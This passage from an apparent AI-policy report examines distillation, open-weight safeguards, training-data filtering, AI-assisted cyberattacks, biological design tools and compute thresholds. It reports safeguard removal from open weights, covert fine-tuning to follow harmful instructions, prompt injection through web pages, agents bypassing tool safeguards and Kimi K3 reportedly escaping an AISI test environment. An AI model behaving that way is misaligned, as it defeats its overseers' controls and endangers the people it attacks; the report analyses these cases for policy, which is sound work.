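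Followers also stop depending on the leaders' models once one follower publishes a capable model. DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone train on the model's outputs, so other developers could distil R1 instead of an American model. Delaying the leaders might postpone the first open-weight model with a dangerous skill, but it would do little to slow the second or third.

Followers also don't inherit the leaders' precautions when they acquire capabilities through distillation. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. A student model learns from whatever answers its developer chooses to collect, and a developer interested in coding has no reason to collect refusals. Even if rules on American companies determined how quickly Moonshot's models improved, Moonshot would still decide how safe those models are.

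Better defences against distillation should lengthen the lag for now, which gives society more time to prepare. But if they succeed, Chinese developers will have to learn to advance without distilling American models, as ByteDance is already trying to do. Zhang's stated reason for giving up distillation was that it could help a company close the gap with its rivals but hardly ever overtake them. Rules on American developers would affect China less if its own developers were independent.

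Kimi K3.1 Pro is an early but unclear test of how much followers depend on distillation. Moonshot published it three weeks after Anthropic announced its results, and it was only 64 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. Moonshot may not have needed Claude, may have already collected enough data from it, or may have switched to Astra.

A clearer test would come if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all blocked extraction for a full generation of models. If the lag then stayed at three to six months, Khan's estimate would be wrong, and so would the idea that leaders set their followers' pace. Both would also be wrong if ByteDance caught up without distilling, or if the leaders paused and Chinese models kept improving at their usual rate long after they had run out of better models to copy.

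## What can duties on a developer achieve once the weights are public?

A developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. A regulator can still fine the company, but can't make it repair or recall copies that other people hold. Duties on developers of open-weight models therefore have to take effect before release. Some precautions taken beforehand have lasting benefits, mainly leaving dangerous material out of the training data and giving defenders time to fix flaws. But no current method makes a published model safe against a determined user.

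### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Comes with the weights, but users can undo it |
| Classifiers that block harmful requests and answers | Work only where a host chooses to run them |
| Monitoring for abuse | Possible only on a hosted service |
| Account bans | Possible only on a hosted service, and a banned user can go elsewhere |
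| Withdrawal of the model | Impossible, though the developer can close its own service |
| Filtering of training data | Largely survives, but users can supply some of what is missing |

Users can often remove the safeguards from models with published weights. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models' hacking skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the refusals didn't stop the testers.

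Safeguards that protect the user are more likely to last than those that protect other people from the user, because the user has no reason to remove their own protection. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page to take over an AI agent that reads it. When CAISI tried publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, none succeeded. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 benefits from that resistance, and so do its customers.

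### What a regulator can require before release

A regulator can wait for evidence of harm before acting on a closed model. In June 2026, for example, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. If a model is open-weight, the regulator must act by the time of release to change what the public gets.

Before release, a regulator can require the developer to test what malicious users could do with the model, let outsiders repeat the tests, and warn the owners of vulnerable software. It can also require a delay, or forbid publication of the weights while still allowing a hosted service, though few current laws go that far.

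A duty to filter training data would have to apply when the developer plans the training run. If a regulator first looks at a model a month before release and finds that it contains too much knowledge about biological weapons, the developer may have to repeat months of pre-training to remove that knowledge properly.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The best evidence on filtering training data comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

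O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pre-training documents in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list and cleared those with fewer than two, which were about 92% of the total. A small language model then classified each remaining document as either about the dangerous topics or ordinary biology. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms.

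The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics, with no measurable loss of other abilities. They also resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering is harder to undo because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, rather than quickly recover knowledge the model was trained to hide.

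Filtering was also cheap. It used less than 1% as much computation as training and took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost less than $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip. A frontier developer has far more text to filter, but it also spends far more on training, so cost is not a good reason to skip filtering.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, helped with this problem. But none of the defences they tried withstood a combination of attacks.

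The experiment was also small. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, and DeepSeek-R1 took about 175 times as much. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The heaviest attack used one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so a well-funded attacker could use far more. The tests measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

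Making the weights themselves resist tampering has proved harder. Researchers have tried training a model against simulated attacks, so that later fine-tuning fails or ruins the model. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method of this type because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. AISI's experience in 2026 suggests that any protections leading open-weight developers now use are still weak.

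### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also measure how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on security challenges in a coding environment.

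Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also addresses whether publishing the larger model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release.

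This is a much better test than counting how often the ordinary version of a model refuses harmful requests. Few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at training models, so the result was probably a cautious estimate of the risk in 2025. It becomes less cautious over time, because the weights stay public while training methods improve. A model that falls just short of a dangerous level at release could therefore exceed it a year later, so a regulator relying on such tests would need to require a safety margin.

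### What Chinese developers did in 2026

Three Chinese developers took such precautions in the second half of 2026, although none of the laws described earlier clearly required them to.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it and selected security partners reviewed the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only those partners had access at first. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

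Two weeks is very short. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may need longer just to reproduce a reported flaw, and users then have to install the update.

Tencent tried to keep offensive cyber skills out of Hy4, which it released on 4 November, by limiting the model's cyber training to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. It excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The company's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

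Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson. They present these moves as a response to China's draft export rules, which would ban exports of some offensive AI. The dates only partly support this. Z.ai's review came two months before the draft. Hy4 came out 19 days after it, but Tencent must have chosen most of the training data earlier, because the model has 770 billion weights, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*. The companies may have known what was coming, or they may have been worried about harm. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models would soon be good enough at hacking, and later at biology, to do real harm.

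GLM-5.3 gives a reason to doubt that a developer can train for defence alone. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them also grew. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai hadn't intended this. On Z.ai's figures, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well behind the 78.0% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The same figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding known flaws. Tencent also trained Hy4 to find flaws, so Hy4 could have the same problem even though Tencent removed the offensive material.

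Outsiders have tested too little to say whether the new precautions work. No independent results for Hy4 appear to be public, and AISI and CAISI don't seem to have published any for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report that the earlier Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI testing environment, which researchers said showed a lack of cyber security controls. Until there are similar tests of the newer models, the only source for the claims about their reduced hacking skill is the developers themselves.

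### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI published a study of what GLM-5.3 could do with security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. Given fixes at this stage, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks were "one-click", meaning the victim has to do something such as open a link.

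Expert attackers have long used software fixes to find the flaws they repair, and closed models could already do this too. Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Its first demonstration of a flaw in Windows took 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Comparing the Firefox result with Epoch AI's doesn't show which model is better at attacking Firefox, because Anthropic counted fixes and Epoch AI counted releases.

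The open weights of GLM-5.3 made it possible to build exploits for people who had neither the expertise nor access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic found that its public models could also build exploits, but only with safeguards that customers can't turn off disabled. Someone with GLM-5.3 and suitable computers needs no permission and leaves no record with a developer. The release therefore mainly changed who can carry out such an attack, about four months after Mythos Preview appeared.

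Epoch AI's study demonstrates a capability but doesn't report any real victims. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could also publish each fix closer to the day it ships the update. Shortening that gap is harder for software that businesses update by hand. Axios notes that most cyberattacks already use known flaws that companies haven't patched, often because they must test updates first or can't shut systems down. Cheaper exploits make those delays more dangerous.

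### The attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used a DeepSeek model to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after breaking into nine organisations, and judged with less certainty that about 140 had been compromised.

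Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person still gave the orders in Chinese. A human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX sometimes entered more than 1,500.

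It is less clear how much the open weights contributed. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX attacks used old techniques that relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that the program isn't stealthy. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Other attackers have used closed models directly. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, one group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around a Taiwanese company's systems, and a hacking-software firm consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

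DeepSeek offered a low price and few obstacles. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At the prices AISI quoted for its own tests, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. The attackers may have used a different version or paid a different price, but a gap that large matters to someone attacking 200 organisations at once. With DeepSeek, they also ran less risk of losing their accounts halfway through.

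It is also unclear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights or paid for a hosted service. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have noticed the traffic and cut it off, so weak monitoring would be more to blame than the publication of the weights.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told NDTV that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek partly because its safeguards are weak, while Western models take more effort to misuse. This suggests that even removable safeguards have some value, since attackers choose the model that is easiest to misuse. A duty to train refusals into an open-weight model could deter some casual misuse, but it would do much less against a group with the time and skill to remove the refusals.

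### How much does one more open model add?

Supporters of open weights argue that regulators should consider a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and their own skills. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss concerned marginal risk. The argument is strong when an equally capable model can already be downloaded, because blocking the new one would deprive honest users of a choice and barely hinder attackers.

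Those honest users gain a lot from open weights. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. A hospital or a bank can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company. Some safety research also needs the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues released the weights of their models so that others could study the effects of filtering.

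But small steps can add up. If every new model is 10% better than the best one already public, each seems to add little risk, yet ten such releases make the best public model 2.6 times as good. A regulator that looked only at marginal risk could approve all ten. OpenAI avoided this problem by also checking whether gpt-oss reached a fixed level of danger.

The increase in capability from one model to the next can also be large. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in British and American government tests in July, and a few weeks later Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai ran its own test, so the scores may not be comparable, but an increase that big would be hard to dismiss as marginal. Defenders also learned of 2,436 vulnerabilities through GLM-5.3, which isn't an argument against openness, but Z.ai could have found and reported them without publishing the weights.

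A duty that applies before release is most useful for the first open-weight model with a dangerous skill, because by the tenth such model there is little left to protect. The regulator has to recognise the first one before its release, which is a good reason to require tests even of developers whose earlier models were harmless.

### Large models still need large computers

A model that is free to download may still cost money to run. Hy4 is about 19 times as large as the largest models that fit on a single gaming chip, and Kimi K3 is about 70 times as large. TeamT5's researchers told NDTV in August that they had yet to see an attack using Kimi K3 and thought the cost of running it was the reason.

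Most users of such a model therefore depend on a host, which can still cut them off when the developer no longer can. This control is partial, because a state-backed group can buy its own machines and a company that only rents out chips may not know which model its customer is running. Hosts' control also weakens as the models that people can run at home improve.

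## Can dangerous capability come from outside the frontier models?

An attacker may not need a frontier model, or even one a few months behind. Researchers can build a specialised model for a field such as biology with a small fraction of the compute a frontier model needs, and downstream developers can make an ordinary model much more capable by giving it tools or training it further. Biological models already fall outside nearly all the rules on frontier developers, but it is unclear how much they would help an attacker. In cyber security, modest models can already do part of the work.

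### What a biological design model does

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, much as a chatbot learns from text. In one common method, the training algorithm hides some letters and the model learns to predict them from the rest. The trained model can then estimate how plausible a new sequence is. Related models can generate new sequences.

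Protein design models narrow the search to a few candidates, such as proteins that should bind to a chosen target. This helps because a chain of 100 amino acids has 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, possible sequences, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them. Other AI models predict the properties of viruses, which helps vaccine developers but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

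A chatbot can help people who know little biology because it explains things in words, but a biological design model produces a sequence or a score, which usually takes an expert to interpret. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* therefore suggests that some of these models could make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lower the skill an attacker needs.

Refusals also work poorly for biological design tools. A chatbot can decline a request because the wording reveals a harmful purpose, but a design model may receive the same sequence from a vaccine researcher and from an attacker. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that safety frameworks based on refusals and content filters don't fit such tools.

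### Who builds them

Universities build most of the publicly documented biological AI models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 released since September 2024, including some general-purpose frontier models. Companies account for a much larger share of the 72 that Epoch considers most notable. An earlier survey by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries. Even the 57 leading tools it studied closely came from 24 countries, according to Zakaria.

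Epoch AI's available estimates of training compute range from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One A100 chip at its full rated speed would finish the smallest of these runs in about five minutes. Epoch estimates that the largest cost in the high millions of dollars, though that much compute would cost about $1.6 million at DeepSeek-V3's reported costs.

Even the largest of these runs used only about a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's law. A model that generates only protein sequences also produces none of the types of output that the EU's guidelines use to identify general-purpose models. The main laws on frontier developers therefore exclude almost every specialised biological model.

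About a fifth of the models in Epoch's list are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and 58 of them build on a single family, ESM-2. ESM-2's developer might have been a useful chokepoint if the model's weights weren't already public.

### How dangerous are they?

Of the 57 leading tools, the survey rated 13 "Red", its highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", which means they need individual follow-up (RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says 61.5% of the Red tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says the survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, which means developers did not generally restrict the riskier tools more.

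Epoch AI found safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models on its list, or about 17 models. Judging by Epoch's percentages, about 11 of those 17 used safety training and six filtered their training data. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion weights, left out certain viral sequences. But when a developer publishes the weights, someone else can fine-tune the model on the missing data. Keeping the weights private also protects less than it does for a frontier model, because a rival laboratory with the training code and data can often afford to train its own copy.

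These figures don't show that the tools are dangerous. Many are used for tasks like drug design and may not need safeguards. The larger problem is that the surveys mostly describe models without testing them. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* points out that a catalogue can record a model's size and whether its weights are available, but doesn't necessarily show what the model enables. Peppin et al. (2025) judged the research on AI and biological risk to be early and often speculative, and found no immediate risk. Newer models may have changed that, although in spring 2026 NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported only steady, incremental progress in these tools.

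### Why did Executive Order 14110 set a lower line for biology?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which California later adopted, and a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government about their cybersecurity, safety testing and other precautions, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

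The thresholds differed a thousandfold because an amount of compute that is ordinary in one field can be exceptional in another. Training a language model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP was unremarkable by 2023, since GPT-3 had used about three times as much in 2020, but a biological model trained with that much compute was among the largest in its field. The lower threshold could also have applied to universities, because 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would cost only about $160,000 at DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP.

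The lower threshold for biological models would probably have remained useful for longer than the general one. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that biological models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then much more slowly. But a lower threshold doesn't help much if compute is a poor guide to danger within biology, which GovAI considers an open question. Epoch AI thinks the quality and supply of data limit these models more than compute does, perhaps especially for capabilities that matter for misuse. A laboratory that fine-tuned ESM-2 on a small set of worrying data could easily have stayed below the threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

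If data is the main constraint, governments might do better to control the most sensitive data. RAND published a plan in August 2026 that includes protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Such controls would work best for data not yet published. They would also hinder medical research that uses the same tools and datasets.

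### Do novices still need a frontier model?

Many advanced biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write some code and interpret the results. An AI agent could do much of this for a novice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites a RAND test in which language-model agents managed some early steps of choosing and operating such tools.

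This gives frontier developers back some control. If a novice needs a frontier agent to use a design model, the agent's developer can watch for suspicious tool use and stop the task. The safeguards would have to apply to the agent itself, because other RAND experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that agents might rebuild restricted tools from published papers and open-source software.

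This control lasts only until an open-weight agent can do the same job, and it does little to stop experts, who can operate the tools themselves. The remaining obstacles for experts are physical, such as the screening of orders by companies that make DNA. Upgraded screening software can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has altered to avoid detection, but it will need regular updates as design tools improve.

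### Getting more out of an ordinary model

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, divide up a long task or try again after a mistake. One example is ARTEX, the program that Vapor Panda used with DeepSeek. Researchers express the benefit of scaffolding or fine-tuning as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to improve the model by the same amount.

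*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which many of these techniques produced more than a twentyfold gain, the top of Heim and Koessler's range. A gain of that size would let a model trained on 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP do as well on a given task as one at California's threshold. The model would still fall below the threshold, because scaffolding uses no training compute.

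These gains don't mean small developers can catch the frontier. They were measured on particular tests, and frontier developers use the same techniques, often training their models to work with tools from the start. If both sides gain equally, the gap remains, but ordinary models still get closer to any fixed level of dangerous capability.

### Could small models repeat Mythos Preview's findings?

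Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding software flaws and in building exploits, the attacks that use them. AISLE, a start-up, replied that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If small models could also find such flaws unaided, restricting access to Mythos Preview would protect much less than it seemed to.

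Mythos Preview found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, because most of the searching is already done when someone shows a model the faulty passage.

A test on known flaws can also fail to show how often a model raises false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code, ten of them flawed, and a small model recognises nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would produce about 509 warnings, of which fewer than 2% would be real, and someone would have to check them all. A model that can build exploits has an advantage because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

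Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. AISLE's claim was about recognising flaws, so it doesn't cast doubt on this result.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities rose above its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false ones. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it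 was much better than the AI tools the project had used before.

A fair comparison would give each model the same code, budget and scaffolding, and count real flaws and false alarms. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at this, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. So AISLE was probably right that finding flaws didn't depend on Mythos Preview, but an attacker also needs an exploit. Open-weight models later became able to build some exploits too, but the Firefox example involved GLM-5.3, a leading model rather than a small one.

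### Too many developers, too little information

Regulating everyone who modifies a model would be a much larger task than regulating those who train one. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows customers to modify them, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

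Many of these developers can't judge the risk they create, because they may know little about how the original model was trained or what safeguards it has. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The original developer knows more about the model but can't predict everything that thousands of customers will do with it.

The EU's rule for developers who modify existing models counts only the compute they add. This avoids covering thousands of small companies, but it misses changes that need little compute and still make a model more dangerous. Williams and colleagues discuss a broader test, which would cover anyone with reason to believe that their changes had probably raised the risk to an unacceptable level. That test would fit the hazard better, but it could miss developers who lack the information to assess the risk, since they may have no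 reason to believe it is unacceptable.

The paper recommends starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers, then adding narrow duties for modifiers who can still create unacceptable risks. This approach is sensible for closed models, whose developers can restrict fine-tuning, although researchers have covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to follow harmful instructions. It is much weaker for open-weight models, and a malicious modifier will not assess the risk honestly even if required to. The paper acknowledges that there are surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

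### Which hazards does this affect now?

These routes already weaken the chokepoint in cyber security. Vapor Panda's attacks, for example, relied on scaffolding and a model that lagged the frontier. Rules on frontier developers can still delay attackers' access to the best exploit-building skills, but they can't stop attackers from using AI for ordinary hacking.

Rules on frontier developers never covered most of the specialised AI tools that could help design biological weapons, so those developers were never a chokepoint for them. These tools might enable a worse attack, but that is still speculative because an attacker would have to make and test the designs. The rules remain more useful against novices, who need a general-purpose model to explain the biology or operate the tools.

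The case that loss of control could come from outside the frontier models is even more speculative. A protein model can't act on its own. Scaffolding can let an ordinary model work for longer without supervision, but there is little evidence that it adds the abilities that would make the model hard to stop.

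## Should the legal threshold follow the frontier or a fixed hazard?

A model can be dangerous without being near the frontier, so lawmakers have to decide whether a legal threshold should rise with the leading models or stay fixed at a known hazard. A rising threshold covers only a few companies, but models below it soon pose dangers that regulators already know about. Fixing the threshold at a hazard brings in more developers every year and relies on tests that are still unreliable. Regulators probably need one threshold for finding new dangers and another for known ones, because no single threshold does both well.

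### Four ways to draw the line

| Design | Example | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute | The size of the training run |
| Frontier-relative compute line | More than a tenth of the largest run so far | How close a developer is to the leaders |
| Fixed-hazard capability line | Can build a working attack on an up-to-date browser | One danger, whoever reaches it |
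| Company line | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | The developer's resources |

The EU, California and New York mainly use fixed compute thresholds. These don't hold hazard fixed, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute each year. DeepSeek-V3 was already well below the EU's threshold. China's draft export rules include a frontier-relative threshold based on rank instead of compute, which would cover any model in the world's top ten.

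### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best available way to choose which models deserve a closer look, but a poor way to decide which safeguards they need. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, and a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute usually gets a worse model.

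In this scheme, a developer that crosses the threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and the results help determine the safeguards. The developer might have to guard the weights closely as a precaution, but could stop if the tests found nothing dangerous. Many false alarms are acceptable if each one requires only some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because the law then doesn't require anyone to test it.

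Developers can measure compute fairly easily. The European Commission's guidelines offer this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reached. *Thomson* (2026) uses the formula to report the compute behind a new family of models. It adds a separate entry for 32 chips that ran another model to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

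Deciding which compute to count is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, or the compute used to generate training data with another model. Two American states could answer differently and so regulate different models under what looks like the same threshold.

### What training compute misses

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that no government has justified choosing 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> over any other number, and that a model's size is becoming a worse guide to its ability. For example, Aya 23, a model with 8 billion weights, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

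BLOOM is about two years older than Aya 23, so the comparison mostly shows that methods improved. This is a good argument for updating thresholds over time, but a weaker one against using compute to compare models of the same age. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was truer in 2024 than it is now, since Grok 3 used far more compute than DeepSeek-R1 but did no better.

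Another objection, made in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that thresholds encourage developers to use less compute. This effect is probably small, because compute is so expensive that every developer already wants to save it. A threshold would mainly matter to a company whose planned run was just above it.

A more serious problem is that people can now buy capability after training ends. Running a trained model is called inference, and a user can spend more compute on it by letting the model reason for longer, try a task many times or work as a team of copies. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

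1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A model that succeeds only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, because an attacker can check whether an exploit runs, but badly for designing a pathogen, because checking each attempt takes laboratory work.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that normally needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model uses more compute during inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they were right, the model would fall below even the EU's threshold. Ansari finds that the thresholds in the EU Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging code all leave out inference compute.

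*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the gains from inference compute eventually level off, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. Inference also costs money on every use, which matters less to an attacker with one valuable target than to one with thousands. But lawmakers can't solve the problem by adding inference compute to the training total, because the sum would depend on how each user runs the model, which nobody knows at release.

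Reinforcement learning is easier to include because the developer does it before release. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later training used so little compute. That advice is now outdated because reinforcement learning takes up a large share of American developers' compute. The EU and California were right to count later training.

### Regulating the company instead

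Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurement problems by regulating any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The rules would cover everything such a company does, including small models like OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

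A threshold based on the company also makes it unnecessary to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so requiring a full report after every small change would make little sense. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

A developer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot among so few companies, and courts already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law. More companies will also pass their fixed $1 billion threshold as budgets grow, though lawmakers would probably need to revise it less often than a compute threshold.

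The main weakness of a threshold that follows the frontier is that a developer that spends less can have the same dangerous capability. DeepSeek may have been above or below the threshold when it released R1, since nobody has confirmed how many chips it had. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer to dangerous models well behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, because new kinds of danger would probably appear at those companies first.

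### How many models would each line cover?

Kumar and Manning (2025) project in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that a fixed compute threshold will cover many more models by 2028. They expected the world's total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

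The table shows medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, while the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Total above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
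| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Comparing 81 models with 15 exaggerates the difference, because 81 is a running total and 15 is not. On the median projections, about 34 new models would pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2028, roughly twice as many as in 2026. The running total matters for a regulator that must keep monitoring old models, while the 34 matters for one that examines only new releases.

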